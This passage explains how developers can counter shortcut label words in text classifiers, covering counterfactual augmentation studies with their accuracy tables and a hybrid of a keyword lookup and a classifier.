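Developers can fill empty groups with counterfactual examples, which are copies of existing texts with one thing changed. For a label word, they can change the word and keep the label. For instance, replacing each type name in the training posts with a randomly chosen one makes the names useless as evidence but leaves the rest of each sentence intact.

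Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, applied this idea to clinical notes, where a caregiver's writing habits can correlate with the diagnosis. They used a language model to generate versions of the notes as a different caregiver might have written them, with the diagnosis unchanged. Classifiers trained with these notes were more accurate on data from a different distribution than classifiers trained with the comparison methods. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instead uses a language model to edit each new text when the classifier is used, rewriting only the parts that express the shortcut. Its theoretical analysis assumes that nothing else about the data has changed.

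The opposite kind of edit changes the evidence for the class and flips the label. Wang and Culotta (2020) did this automatically in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* by replacing words such as "good" with their antonyms. Training with these examples raised accuracy on counterfactual texts written by people by 12% to 25%.

Such gains may not extend to kinds of evidence that the edits don't change. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples from SNLI. In some versions of the training set, half the examples were edited copies, and each of these versions used only one kind of edit. The table shows accuracy on test examples with four kinds of edit.

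| Training examples | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Half with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Half with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |

Each kind of edit raised accuracy by more than 4 points on test examples edited the same way and lowered it on all the other kinds shown. This happens because an original and its edited copy have different labels but share every word the edit left alone, so those words look irrelevant even if they are good evidence elsewhere. Joshi and He proved that, in a simplified linear model, editing too few of the genuine features can be worse than adding no counterfactuals.

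An exception was BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, where training with replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested.

Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. The people who edited the SNLI examples often created contradictions by adding a negation, which made "not" a better clue to the contradiction class. On MNLI examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on the original examples but 55.7% after training on the edited data.

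### When to keep the words

All these remedies help only if the label word will be missing or misleading when the classifier is in use. If the word will reliably be there, removing its influence makes the classifier worse. In the two-feature example, the balanced classifier is right 80% of the time, so it is better only if the label word predicts the correct label in fewer than 80% of new texts.

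A lookup can replace the classifier when the label word nearly always indicates the correct class. On the ISOT corpus, Verma's perfect classifier for the subject field had a vocabulary of nine tokens. Sorting those articles into the two collections therefore doesn't require training BERT, though the lookup would be useless for judging whether a new article is true.

A lookup takes little compute, and anyone can read its rules. It can also return no match, whereas a classifier will usually output some class even when the word it depends on is missing. Searching only the title or a fixed field reduces the risk from misleading mentions.

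If only some texts contain the label word, developers can use a lookup for those texts and a classifier trained without label words for the rest. In the earlier example, one classifier was right on 99% of texts with the label word and 65% of texts without it, while another was right on 90% and 80%. Suppose a lookup is also right on 99% of texts with the label word, and the second classifier handles the rest. The table shows the overall accuracy.

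| Method | 80% of texts contain the word | 10% of texts contain the word |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that relies heavily on the word | 92.2% | 68.4% |
| Classifier that relies on it less | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Lookup, then the second classifier | 95.2% | 81.9% |

The combination does best in both settings, provided the words the lookup finds are still right 99% of the time. Developers can watch for changes by counting the texts without a match and checking a sample of the matches by hand. That count would rise at once if a court redesigned its title page, but only the manual check would detect a change in what the old words mean.
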